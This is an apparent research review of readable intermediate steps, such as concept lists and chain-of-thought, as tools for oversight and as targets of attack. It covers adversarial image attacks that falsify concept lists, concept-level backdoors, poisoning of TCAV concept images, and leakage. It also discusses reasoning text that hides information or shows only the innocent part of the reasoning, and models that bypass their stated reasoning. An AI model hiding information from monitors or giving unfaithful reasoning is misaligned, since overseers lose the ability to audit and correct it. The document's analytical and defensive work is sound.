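# Human-readable intermediate representations as oversight aids and attack surfaces

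## Readable intermediate steps and the ways they can mislead

Most modern AI systems turn an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps that nobody can read. Some designers add a step that people can read. A program that grades arthritis from a knee x-ray may first list findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then compute the grade from that list. A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers. Such a step is called a readable intermediate. It is useful for safety because an overseer (the person or program responsible for checking the system) can inspect it. But attackers can also target it, and training can change what information it carries without changing how it looks.

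### From input to output

Very different systems share a two-part structure. One part turns the input x into a readable intermediate z, and the other, the head, turns z into the output y. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this structure its standard form for lists of named concepts, y = f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concept scores and f maps the scores to a prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the same structure, with a set of concept detectors and a front-end model that combines their results.

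| Type of intermediate | Input x | Readable intermediate z | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept list | Photograph of a bird | "Black wings, hooked beak" | Species |
| Skeleton | Video of a person moving | Stick figure of joint positions, frame by frame | Name of the action |
| Scene graph | Photograph of a street | Objects and relations: "man, riding, bicycle" | Answer to a question about the picture |
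| Chain-of-thought (CoT) | Question or task | Written reasoning | Answer or action |

The rows differ in what the model can use to produce its answer, and this difference matters throughout. In a concept bottleneck model, the head receives only z. With chain-of-thought, a single network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and it still has access to the question when it writes the answer.

### What an overseer hopes to gain

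Overseers want to catch errors before anyone acts on a model's output. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious cases, so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone. However, the industry-run Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity for oversight.

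A more ambitious hope is that people can correct the intermediate steps by hand. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact on the film, so she changes that entry and the head recomputes the grade. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the effect of such edits in a system whose intermediate is a caption. The experimenters took test images from the 20 classes the system most often misclassified, added one correct concept to each caption and left the classifier unchanged. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across the datasets; on flower photographs it went from 60.6 to 72.8 percent. However, they drew the added concept from the image's true class, so these gains are for a corrector who already knows the right answer.

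If changing a single word in z can repair an output, it can presumably also spoil one. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) therefore treats the concept layer as an attack surface.

Readable intermediate steps can also help locate the cause of a failure. If both the grade and the list of findings were wrong, the fault probably lies in how the system processed the x-ray; if the list was right, the fault is probably in the head. Korbak and colleagues report that written reasoning has similarly helped developers notice when a model's test score reflected memorised answers or a bug in the test software. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, groups these oversight tasks as auditing, monitoring and investigating. For all three, z has to be more than readable.

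### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An intermediate representation is *readable* if a person can understand it. It is *true* if its content matches the input. It is *faithful* if it correctly shows what produced the output, and it is a *real bottleneck* if all the information used for the output must pass through it. Any one of these properties can fail while the other three hold, as the x-ray program shows.

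If the program produces ten correct scores without column names, the radiologist cannot read z, even though it is true, faithful and a bottleneck, since the head uses only those scores. If the names are restored but a scratch on the film produces the entry "bone spur: present", the list is legible and the grade still comes from exactly what it contains, but the list is false.

Faithfulness is harder to isolate. Suppose the list correctly records a bone spur and a narrowed joint, and presents the narrowing as the main reason for the grade, but the head's formula gives narrowing no weight. Both findings are on the film, and no information reached the head by another route, yet the reader still gets the wrong idea of where the grade came from.

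Only the bottleneck property fails when the head also has a direct connection to the raw x-ray, but that connection happens not to affect the output for this patient. The list is still readable, true and faithful here, but it may not be faithful for the next patient, because the direct connection could affect that patient's output.

An intermediate is *plausible* if it looks normal to whoever checks it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,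 since the judge will rely on it. They also think it is unproductive to ask only whether a method is faithful or not. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and the practical question is how often and where it is wrong.

The bottleneck property needs separate attention because chain-of-thought has it only for hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it out as text. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written reasoning. The model can complete a short chain internally, whatever text it writes, so chain-of-thought is optional for easy tasks. Korbak and colleagues caution that even on a hard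 task, the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

### Four failure patterns

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the output, the explanation or both, and by whether a human observer would agree with the result. That scheme suits attacks that change something visible. Readable intermediate steps can also fail when nothing visible is wrong, so a fuller list needs four patterns.

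In a **false display**, z is false and y stays the same. For example, the x-ray program omits a bone spur from its list, but the grade is still right because the other findings point to the same grade. The omission can still do harm, because a surgeon may use the list itself, and an investigator who later relies on it will look for faults in the wrong place.

**False output.** Somebody or something alters z so that y becomes false. The head works as designed and returns the grade that the false list implies. Because z and y agree, only a comparison with x would reveal the error.

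**Hidden content** is the pattern in which z is true on its face but carries extra information. Scores of 0.91 and 0.94 both mean "bone spur present" to a reader, but the difference between them can encode something else, such as which hospital took the image. In concept models this is usually called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes it to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but ordinarily doesn't penalise it for holding other information. In information-theoretic terms, training raises I(Z;C), the information that a score Z gives about its concept C, but does nothing to reduce I(Z;X|C), the information that the score still gives about the input X once the concept is known. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the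 training objective.

This is why Almudévar and colleagues deny that such models have a bottleneck at all. The models do have one in the broad sense, since everything passes through the scores. But the scores can carry information beyond their stated meanings, and a reader sees only those meanings. This also makes correction by hand less reliable, because a user who overwrites the bone-spur score also overwrites any other information it held.

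In a **bypass**, z is readable, but the output comes wholly or partly by another route. Koh and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a network produces both the concept list and the prediction from the same input, so editing the list doesn't change the prediction. In the other, the head receives both the list and the raw input, so an edit may or may not change the prediction.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably language models' decisions follow from their intermediate steps. They had twelve openly available models fill in a structured form before giving a decision. Depending on the task, the form was a grading rubric, a set of fact-checking questions, a database query or a step-by-step trace of a short program. In each task a fixed rule computes the decision from the form (adding up rubric points, for instance), so every edit to the form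 implies exactly one correct new decision. They first counted how often a model's decision followed from its own form. Then they edited the form, asked again and counted how often the decision followed from the form both before and after the edit.

On three of the four datasets, the second figure averaged 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first. In fact-checking, it fell from about 72 to 49 percent. The most striking drop was from 74 to 16 percent, for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on program traces.

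Part of the gap arises because a model may accept the edited rubric but add up the points wrongly. When Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the final computation to an external tool, the gap fell below 3 points in most configurations, and they conclude that much of it had come from difficulty in applying the rule. With program traces, however, the more capable models apparently computed the result directly from the program's source code and ignored the edited trace, which is a true bypass. The tool also prevents this, because it computes the decision only from the form that the model passes to it. Firmer instructions to follow the edited form gave small and inconsistent gains.

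The models followed edits to z that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to correct z by hand. Repairs apply only to items the model had got wrong, which may be harder, so the comparison is imperfect. If the result holds up, a readable intermediate is easier to sabotage than to fix. The experiments switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results apply more to structured forms than to long chains of thought.

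### Two sources of corruption

An *outside attacker* alters inputs, prompts or training data to corrupt the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. After deployment, the attacker changes the input x without changing the system. The altered input, called an adversarial example, resembles the original but leads to a wrong result. In a system with a readable intermediate, the damage may appear in the intermediate z, the output y or both. During training, the attacker can insert or modify training examples, which is called poisoning.

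Experiments on adversarial examples limit how much the attacker may change the input. Under this limit, called the *perturbation budget*, the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′ must not exceed a fixed number ε. For images, researchers measure distance by the number of pixels that change, the largest change to any one pixel, or the overall size of the change. A success rate means little without the budget, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture. Text has no equally natural measure of distance. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so attacks on text have to preserve meaning, which is harder to measure than changes to pixels.

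Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its internal parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can usually only submit inputs and observe outputs.

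A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to put the trigger into an input. Ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger.

The most common defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have lasted, but note that it requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. They also recount how researchers published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then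 broke them. One team broke 13 in a single study, so how convincing a reported defence is depends on the strength of the attacks its developers tested it against.

*Training pressure* is the tendency of training to favour whatever raises the reward or lowers the loss. It comes from the training objective rather than an attacker, and it can shape the intermediate and the head together. In leakage, for example, a concept score carries a little extra information, which training tends to keep if it improves the final prediction. For chain-of-thought, Korbak and colleagues distinguish direct pressure from indirect. Pressure is direct when the developer rewards the reasoning text itself, say for being short or free of offensive content. It is indirect when the developer rewards only the final answer for looking good, and the reasoning changes too because the same weights produce both.

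An attacker's changes affect chosen inputs, so an overseer may be able to compare a corrupted case with a normal one. Training pressure affects every input, including the overseer's test inputs, so there may be no uncorrupted version to compare with. Attacks on inputs mostly produce false displays and false outputs, while hidden content and bypass more likely come from training pressure.

### The check that a reader would make

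Whatever its source, a corrupted intermediate is a serious problem if it still passes the check its reader would make. An attack that turns a bird's concept list into gibberish is only a nuisance, because somebody will notice it. Whether a corruption seems plausible depends on the reader, who may be a person comparing a list with a photograph, a viewer watching a stick figure move, a program that looks for unlikely relations in a scene graph, or a monitor reading a page of reasoning.

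People do not check explanations especially strictly. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied image classifiers that explain each decision by showing similar-looking patches from stored example images. They replaced a bird classifier's stored patches with pieces of car photographs, and it still identified bird species with 85 percent accuracy, though its explanations now showed car parts. Readers may miss the mismatch because the patches are small and, Baniecki and Biecek argue, people tend to find the resemblance they expect. They also planted a backdoor in a skin lesion classifier, so that adding a trigger to an image changed the diagnosis but not the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that classifiers of signals such as heart recordings can likewise be made to give a wrong decision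 with an explanation stable enough to pass an audit.

What a check can catch also depends on what the reader has available. A reader with both x and z, and time to compare them, can in principle detect a false display or a false output, while a reader with only z has to judge whether it looks normal. Even careful comparison doesn't reveal hidden content or bypass, because everything the reader can see in z is true. To expose them, an overseer has to change z and check whether y changes accordingly, as Somov and colleagues did, or examine what the head actually receives.

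## Image attacks that change a model's stated concepts

These attacks are easiest to study in concept bottleneck models, because the head receives only the concept scores. If an attacker alters a photograph so that the scores change, the reader sees a false list of concepts, though the head may still give the right answer.

### Training and correcting the model

Koh and colleagues train on examples that each contain an input x, the correct output y and the true value of every concept. Concept scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and a concept counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

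A developer can train the concept predictor g and the head f in three ways. With *independent* training, g learns from images and true concept values, while f learns from true concept values and outputs, so f doesn't receive g's mistaken predictions until the model is in use. With *sequential* training, the developer trains g first and then trains f on the scores g produces, which lets f adapt to g's recurring errors. *Joint* training adjusts both parts together to reduce the weighted sum L_Y + λL_C, where L_Y measures errors in the output, L_C measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count.

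Under joint training, errors in the output also change how the model learns to score concepts. This tends to make the output more accurate and the concepts less accurate, and it is one way that leakage arises. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) compared joint and sequential training on bird photographs. The jointly trained model misidentified 19 percent of the birds and got 13 percent of the concepts wrong, compared with 24 and 7 percent under sequential training.

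When a user corrects a score, f recomputes the output but g does not change, so the same mistake can recur on the next image. The correction also has no effect unless f gives that score some weight.

### How an answer survives a false list

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a crow from three scores: a for black wings, b for a thick beak and c for a red breast. Its head outputs "yes" when 2a + b − c − 1 > 0. A clear photograph of a crow gives scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and a sum of 1.5. An attacker then alters the pixels until the scores are (0.9, 0.3, 0.7). The sum falls to 0.4, so the output is still "yes", but two of the three scores have crossed the 0.5 threshold and now describe a crow with a red breast and no thick beak.

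The attacker can change entries b and c almost freely without changing the head's answer. With a fixed at 0.9, the answer changes only if c exceeds b by at least 0.8, which happens for only 2 percent of the possible pairs of b and c.

Changing the answer takes a different attack. The shortest path from the original scores to the point where the head switches to "no" ends at (0.4, 0.55, 0.35), a distance of about 0.61. Along that path, only one entry, black wings, crosses its threshold. Since an attack may change the answer without changing most of the list, or change the list without changing the answer, testing for one provides little evidence about the other.

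### Changing the list through the pixels

Sinha and colleagues attacked the list. Writing δ for the change to the image, their attacker solves this problem:

maximise the difference between the concepts for x and for x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for both images.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget. In practice, the attacker has full access to the model and takes many small steps that raise a weighted sum of two terms. One term rewards movement in the chosen concept scores, and the other rewards keeping the original prediction. The search stops if the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

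Sinha and colleagues tried three versions. *Erasure* pushes a present concept below the threshold, *introduction* raises absent concepts above it, and *confounding* does both. Each produces a false list of concepts. To illustrate the harm, they describe an x-ray model that reports a severe bone spur where there is none. The arthritis grade is unchanged, but a doctor who reads the list might prescribe drugs or even surgery.

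The three datasets were handwritten digits with 12 concepts, photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and knee x-rays with 10 clinical findings. The experimenters drew 500 random test samples from each dataset and skipped those where the model's output was wrong or its concept list was poor before the attack. The success rates therefore apply only to images that the model had handled reasonably well.

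They also tested a *hybrid* training scheme of their own, which trains only the concept predictor for the first half of the run and then both parts together at a lower learning rate. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For x-rays, where findings are measured on a scale, the attack counted as a success if it moved the score by more than 2.

| Model under attack | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
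|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary attack that ignores concepts | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint with defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid with defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The top row shows that ordinary attacks rarely remove concepts as a side effect. An attacker who aims to remove concepts succeeds with about two thirds of the targeted ones in a jointly trained model.

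Introduction attacks on the bird model kept 92 percent of the original concepts and added new ones equal to 33 percent of the original list. On digits, the added concepts equalled 114 percent of the original list, so the attack more than doubled it. The digit result is less alarming than it looks because false digit concepts are much easier to notice than an extra wing colour on a bird. Ten of the 12 digit concepts name the digit ("is a 4", "is a 7"), and the other two record curved and straight lines. An attack that adds so many entries must be adding false digit names, and a reader who sees "is a 4" and "is a 7" in one list will know that something is wrong.

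Confounding changed the bird lists the most. Under joint training, the overlap between the lists before and after the attack fell to 0.20, so only two of every ten concepts that appeared in either list appeared in both.

The visibility of these attacks is less certain. Sinha and colleagues judged it by the size of the budget and did not ask people to look at the images. They set ε to 30 for digits, 0.2 for birds and 10 for x-rays without giving a common scale, so the table's columns can't be compared as if each attack could change the images by the same amount. If 0.2 is a fraction of the full brightness range, it is about six times the 8/255 limit used in many image-attack experiments, and a careful viewer might well notice the change.

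### Is sequential training safer?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack. They argue that concepts learned together with the output are more likely to pick up accidental correlations with it, which an attacker can exploit. The erasure results fit this, most clearly on digits (67 percent for joint training against 44 for sequential). On birds the gap is 10 points, but the reported variation between training runs is 7 points for joint training and 4 for sequential. For introduction attacks on birds, the gap is only 3 points (33 against 30 percent).

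The confounding attack on x-rays showed the opposite pattern, moving the findings by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one. The smallest shift in any finding was 0.35 under sequential training and 0.13 under joint training. Sinha and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, although x-rays are the only dataset they class as high risk.

Both x-ray results could be correct, because they measure different things. Erasure attacks target one finding at a time and are scored only on large shifts, while confounding attacks target all ten findings together and are scored on the average shift. A sequential model might resist a large change to one finding but still be vulnerable to moderate changes across the whole list. On this evidence, sequential training gives a more accurate list on ordinary images and some protection against erasure, but a hospital could not justify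 choosing it as safer in general.

### What the defence achieved

Their defence is adversarial training on the concepts. The developer alters each training image slightly to make the concept scores as wrong as possible, and trains the model to give the true scores anyway. Combined with hybrid training, this cut erasure to 18, 23 and 1 percent. The digit figure may slightly overstate the defence's effectiveness. In their comparison across budgets, the defended model lost 22 percent of targeted concepts at the budget where the joint model lost 67 percent.

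The defense considerably reduced accuracy on birds. Species errors on unaltered photographs rose from 19 percent for the joint model to 28 percent for the defended hybrid. Concept errors reached 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for the undefended sequential model. With 112 concepts, that is about 20 wrong entries per bird instead of 8. A reader of the defended list is therefore better protected against attacks but less accurately informed when there is no attack. The x-ray model fared better, with slightly fewer concept errors but less accurate grades.

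Sinha and colleagues also ran the same three attacks against the defended models and raised the attack budget. This was a fair test because the attacker could use the defended model's own gradients, which show how changes to each pixel affect the model's scores. At the largest budget for the bird images, one attack removed 99 percent of concepts from the joint model and 36 percent from the defended one. However, they did not adapt any attack to the defence, for instance by changing the quantity it maximises or restarting the search from many points.

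The x-ray result especially needs such a test. Attacks normally succeed more often with a larger budget, but doubling it left the erasure rate at 1 percent. Either the model is very stable or the search got stuck, and we can't tell which from the published numbers. Stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences, so 1 percent is best read as the success rate of these attacks on this model.

### Protecting the answer instead of the list

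A developer can also accept that attackers will corrupt some concepts and try to keep the answer right anyway. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, take this approach. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a neural network estimates attributes such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and the head is a probability model of how attributes and classes go together. The probability of a class is

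P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) · P(y | a),

where the sum runs over every combination of attributes a. The network supplies the first factor and the circuit the second. Chen and Zhao prove that an attack on the image can shift the final probabilities no further than it shifts the attribute probabilities, so this kind of head doesn't amplify the damage.

Their robust version changes how the model adds up evidence, so that a combination of attributes that nearly matches a class counts in that class's favour. In their example, a no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash. If an attack makes the network detect blue instead of red, the combination "blue, round, slash" matches no real sign well, and the ordinary circuit may choose another class. The robust version still counts it as evidence for a no-entry sign, much as an error-correcting code would. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes,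 the model can tolerate errors in up to (d − 1)/2 attributes, rounded down.

One test showed the model images of five handwritten digits and asked for their sum. When attacks with a budget of 0.11 targeted one digit at a time, the ordinary circuit's accuracy fell below 40 percent, while the robust version's stayed above 80 percent. Strong attacks still reduced accuracy on the attacked attribute to nearly zero, so the defence protected the sum, but the model's stated concepts still showed the wrong digit.

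For someone reading the list, the robust version replaces a false output with a false display. This can still help the reader. In the ordinary circuit, a false digit and a false sum may agree, but in the robust one the digits don't add up to the stated total, so anyone who checks the arithmetic will notice. Most real heads are harder to check than addition.

The protection also depends on how many attributes differ between classes. Chen and Zhao restricted which attribute combinations could occur in their datasets, so that any two classes differed in at least three to five attributes. Closely related bird species might differ in only one or two. On traffic signs, the advantage shrank under stronger attacks because the network had learned to infer one attribute from another (diamond-shaped signs in the data were always white), and an attack on one attribute corrupted the rest. Adversarial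 training reduced this effect.

They also raised the tolerance until every combination of digits counted as a near miss for every class. Accuracy dropped to 29.9 percent and was identical with and without an attack, because the model no longer used the image.

### Very large distances

Stability of that kind is a useful thing to keep in mind when reading Sridhar, who measured how far concept scores must move before the model changes its answer. The experiments used 15 bird species, 312 concepts and a head that computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. For such a head, the shortest change that makes species t overtake species y has a simple length:

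distance = (lead of y over t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖,

where w_t and w_y are the lists of weights that the head gives to the concepts for each species. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards longer distances, with a strength λ_s.

| Strength λ_s | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
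| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

Sridhar summarises the defence as raising the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2 percent of the baseline, but no setting in the published results does both. The model with a distance above 4,200 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the one that lost 2.0 points had a distance of 14.30.

The larger figure also exceeds the greatest possible distance between two concept lists. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so that distance is at most √312, or about 17.7. If the nearest different answer were 4,200 away, no possible list could reach it, and the head would name the same species for every bird. With 15 about equally common species, it would be right about 7 percent of the time. This model was right 61.6 percent of the time, so its head does respond to the concepts, and 4,249.58 can't be the distance to the nearest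 possible list that produces a different answer. Sridhar may have measured distances to target species that the model never predicts, or used the second of the paper's two formulas, which doesn't always return the shortest change.

Even 14.30 is hard to believe as a literal distance, since it corresponds to switching about 204 of the 312 concepts completely on or off. A bird's distance to the boundary can't exceed its distance to any bird that the model assigns to a different species. Two birds are unlikely to differ on 204 concepts, because many of the 312 are alternatives to one another, such as different colours for the same wing.

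The trend does show that the penalty makes the head less sensitive to its concepts. Under the formula, the numbers can also grow without limit, because training can shrink the difference between the weights and let the constant terms in the head decide the answer. Suppose the crow model's rule became 0.02a + 0.01b − 0.01c + 1 > 0. The distance from the original scores to the boundary would be about 42, although no two lists of three scores are more than 1.8 apart, so the answer would always be "yes". Neither an attack on the concept list nor a correction by hand could change it. Sridhar doesn't report whether corrections still worked after the defence, which would be the most informative thing to measure next.

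Sridhar describes the attacks as small changes to pixels but computes all the distances directly on concept scores. The only pixel attacks shown are on two images of albatrosses. In both, the undefended model changed its answer and the defended one kept it, but two images are too few to establish a success rate.

Sridhar tries to fill the gap with a mathematical argument. If a change to the image can move the concept scores by at most L times its own size, then moving the scores by D requires an image change of at least D/L. This is correct, but Sridhar gives no value for L, and the guarantee is weak if L is very large, as it can be in a deep network. Sridhar also claims that a larger concept change always needs a larger image change, but this doesn't follow. Some concepts may be easy to move by changing pixels and others hard, so a big change to an easy one can require a smaller image change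 than a small change to a hard one.

Of the attacks described so far, only those by Sinha and colleagues and by Chen and Zhao altered the image in more than a couple of examples. Sridhar's measurements apply to an attacker who can already write to the concept layer.

### Backdoors and the case for named concepts

Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottleneck models should resist attacks better than prototype models, the patch-based classifiers they broke. Labels fix the meaning of each concept during training, so an attacker can't swap in pieces of cars, as the two researchers did with the bird classifier's patches. Any shortcut the model learns would also have a name, and a reader can compare a named concept with the picture, which should make a backdoor easier to discover than it would be from highlighted patches.

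They argue this without having run experiments on concept models, but the contrast with prototypes is real. On skin lesions, their disguised backdoor worked on 82 to 91 percent of images with the trigger, depending on the network. A version that produced misleading evidence for the new diagnosis reached 97 percent on one network.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, had already built a backdoor for concept bottleneck models when Baniecki and Biecek wrote that nobody had studied them. The attacker picks a set of trigger concepts, gives them fixed values in a small share of the training examples, and relabels those examples as a chosen target class. The trained model behaves normally until the same concept values appear together. In the basic attack, CAT, the attacker uses trigger concepts that matter little to the target class. In the stronger one,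 CAT+, the attacker adds concepts one at a time, choosing the concept and value most strongly associated with the target.

In the bird experiments, the trigger covered 20 of 116 concepts. With 2 percent of the training data poisoned, CAT+ caused the model to assign 78 percent of triggered examples to the target class, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 80.7 to 80.3 percent. With 10 percent poisoned, the success rate rose to 93 percent, but clean accuracy fell to 75.5 percent, a drop that a developer who kept good records might notice. The basic attack succeeded 24 percent of the time with 2 percent poisoned and 59 percent with 10 percent poisoned. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, neither version exceeded a success rate of about 65 percent.

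The 93 percent success rate overstates how well the attack works. Success varied greatly with the target class, and the main results use one of the easiest classes. They also don't include a comparison with an unpoisoned model given the same trigger. CAT+ picks concept values that go with the target class, so overwriting 20 of them might push even a clean model towards that class. The rise from 78 to 93 percent shows that poisoning contributes, but not how much of the 93 percent is due to it.

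The biggest gap is again the image, because Lai and colleagues tested the attack by writing the trigger directly into the concept scores after the network had processed the photograph. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this, and they leave open the problem of finding an altered image that looks like the original but makes the concept predictor output the trigger. Sinha and colleagues' attacks suggest that changing pixels can shift many concept scores, but setting a particular 20 of them to particular values at once is harder. The success rates for CAT and CAT+ apply only if the attacker has already done this.

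Lai and colleagues tested whether people could spot the altered concept representations. Three computer vision experts examined the representations of 60 birds, half of them with the trigger, and got F1 scores of 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. F1 combines the share of altered examples that a judge finds with the share of the judge's picks that are correct. Labeling every example as altered would have scored 0.667, about the same as the best expert. GPT-4 with vision scored between 0.605 and 0.652 in three attempts.

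This result weakens Baniecki and Biecek's argument, though there were only three judges, and they judged from the concept representations, whereas Baniecki and Biecek have in mind a reader who compares the concept names with the picture. They are right that named concepts expose this kind of backdoor, since the trigger consists of up to 20 visible entries, while the prototype backdoor could leave the explanation unchanged. But the list has 116 entries, and the original human annotations of these birds contain many errors, so a wrong entry looks ordinary. Someone still has to check the entries against the image to detect the backdoor.

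*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by the same researchers, proposes ConceptGuard, a defence that doesn't rely on readers. It sorts the concepts into groups by the similarity of their names, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is "olive eyes", it can corrupt only the classifier whose group contains that concept, and the others outvote it.

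The method is mathematically guaranteed to resist triggers up to a certain size, but the guarantee is hard to extend to long triggers. In the worst case, every trigger concept falls in a different group and switches one vote from the correct class to the attacker's, which cuts the lead by two. A trigger of 20 scattered concepts could therefore overturn a lead of up to 40 votes. To guarantee safety against it, a developer would need more than 40 classifiers, each with fewer than three of the 116 concepts on average, and classifiers with so little information may not agree often enough to produce a lead that large. Triggers whose concepts cluster in a few groups are much easier to outvote.

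### Attacks on the images that define a concept

Some tools, such as TCAV, look for concepts in networks that have no concept layer. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, an analyst collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, then finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two sets. TCAV measures whether moving along that direction raises the network's confidence that an image shows a zebra. The analyst gets a score for "striped", but its meaning depends entirely on the example pictures.

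Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example pictures that TCAV uses to define a concept. They changed each picture slightly, by at most 8/255 per pixel, so that the network represented it like a set of unrelated images. This made a plainly relevant concept, such as scales for snakes, appear much less important in TCAV's results. In a targeted version, they changed pictures of corgis so that the network represented them more like honeycomb texture, and corgis then appeared to be important for recognising honeycombs. The effect varied by layer and class. For one snake class, the score for scales hardly changed at one layer and dropped sharply at the next.

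This attack changes neither the classifier nor the images it classifies, so accuracy tests cannot detect it. It also takes little effort. Brown and Kvinge altered a set of about 40 concept pictures and distorted every later analysis that used them, whereas Sinha and colleagues' attacker has to alter every image whose concept list is to be falsified.

The same altered pictures also distorted the output of a second tool, which generates images to illustrate what a part of the network responds to. On a measure of visual difference, images from two runs with separate sets of clean pictures were 0.26 apart, while those from the attacked run were about 1.4 from either. The attacker doesn't need access to the analyst's own network, because stripe pictures altered to target one network also made stripes appear unimportant for recognizing zebras in two networks of different design. An analyst who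 gets the same answer from several networks may therefore be repeating the same error, unless the concept pictures also come from separate sources.

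## Training that hides information in concept scores and generated maps

Ordinary training can cause leakage, in which a correct concept score also carries information beyond the concept. A concept list can therefore mislead its reader even when nobody has tampered with the images, the training data or the pictures that define the concepts.

### Two kinds of leakage

Researchers define leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit. Learning the answer to a yes/no question removes one bit of uncertainty if both answers were equally likely. Unrelated things have zero mutual information. In symbols, I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is the uncertainty about B and H(B|A) is the uncertainty left after learning A.

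Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the definitions that recent work uses. *Task leakage* occurs when I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), meaning that the score contains more information about the correct output than the true concept does. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning that the score for one concept contains more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does. For example, if bone spurs and narrowed joints tend to occur together, the true value for bone spurs already contains some information about narrowing, and there is leakage only if the bone-spur score contains more.

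### A correct score that gives away the answer

Suppose a model must answer yes or no about each photograph, and its only concept is "striped". Half the photographs show stripes, half the correct answers are yes, and stripes have nothing to do with the answer. After training, the model produces these scores:

| Stripes | Correct answer | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
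| Present | No | 0.8 | 1 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absent | No | 0.1 | 0 |

A reader who takes any score above 0.5 to mean "striped" is right every time. The true concept is independent of the answer, so I(C;Y) = 0, and a head that received only "striped" or "not striped" could do no better than guess. But the head receives four different scores, each of which occurs with only one answer. If it outputs yes at 0.2 and 0.9 and no at 0.1 and 0.8, it is right about every photograph, so I(Ĉ;Y) is one bit.

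The head must be nonlinear to do this, because the correct answers alternate as the score rises. A head with a single cutoff, such as "yes above 0.15", gets only three of the four cases right.

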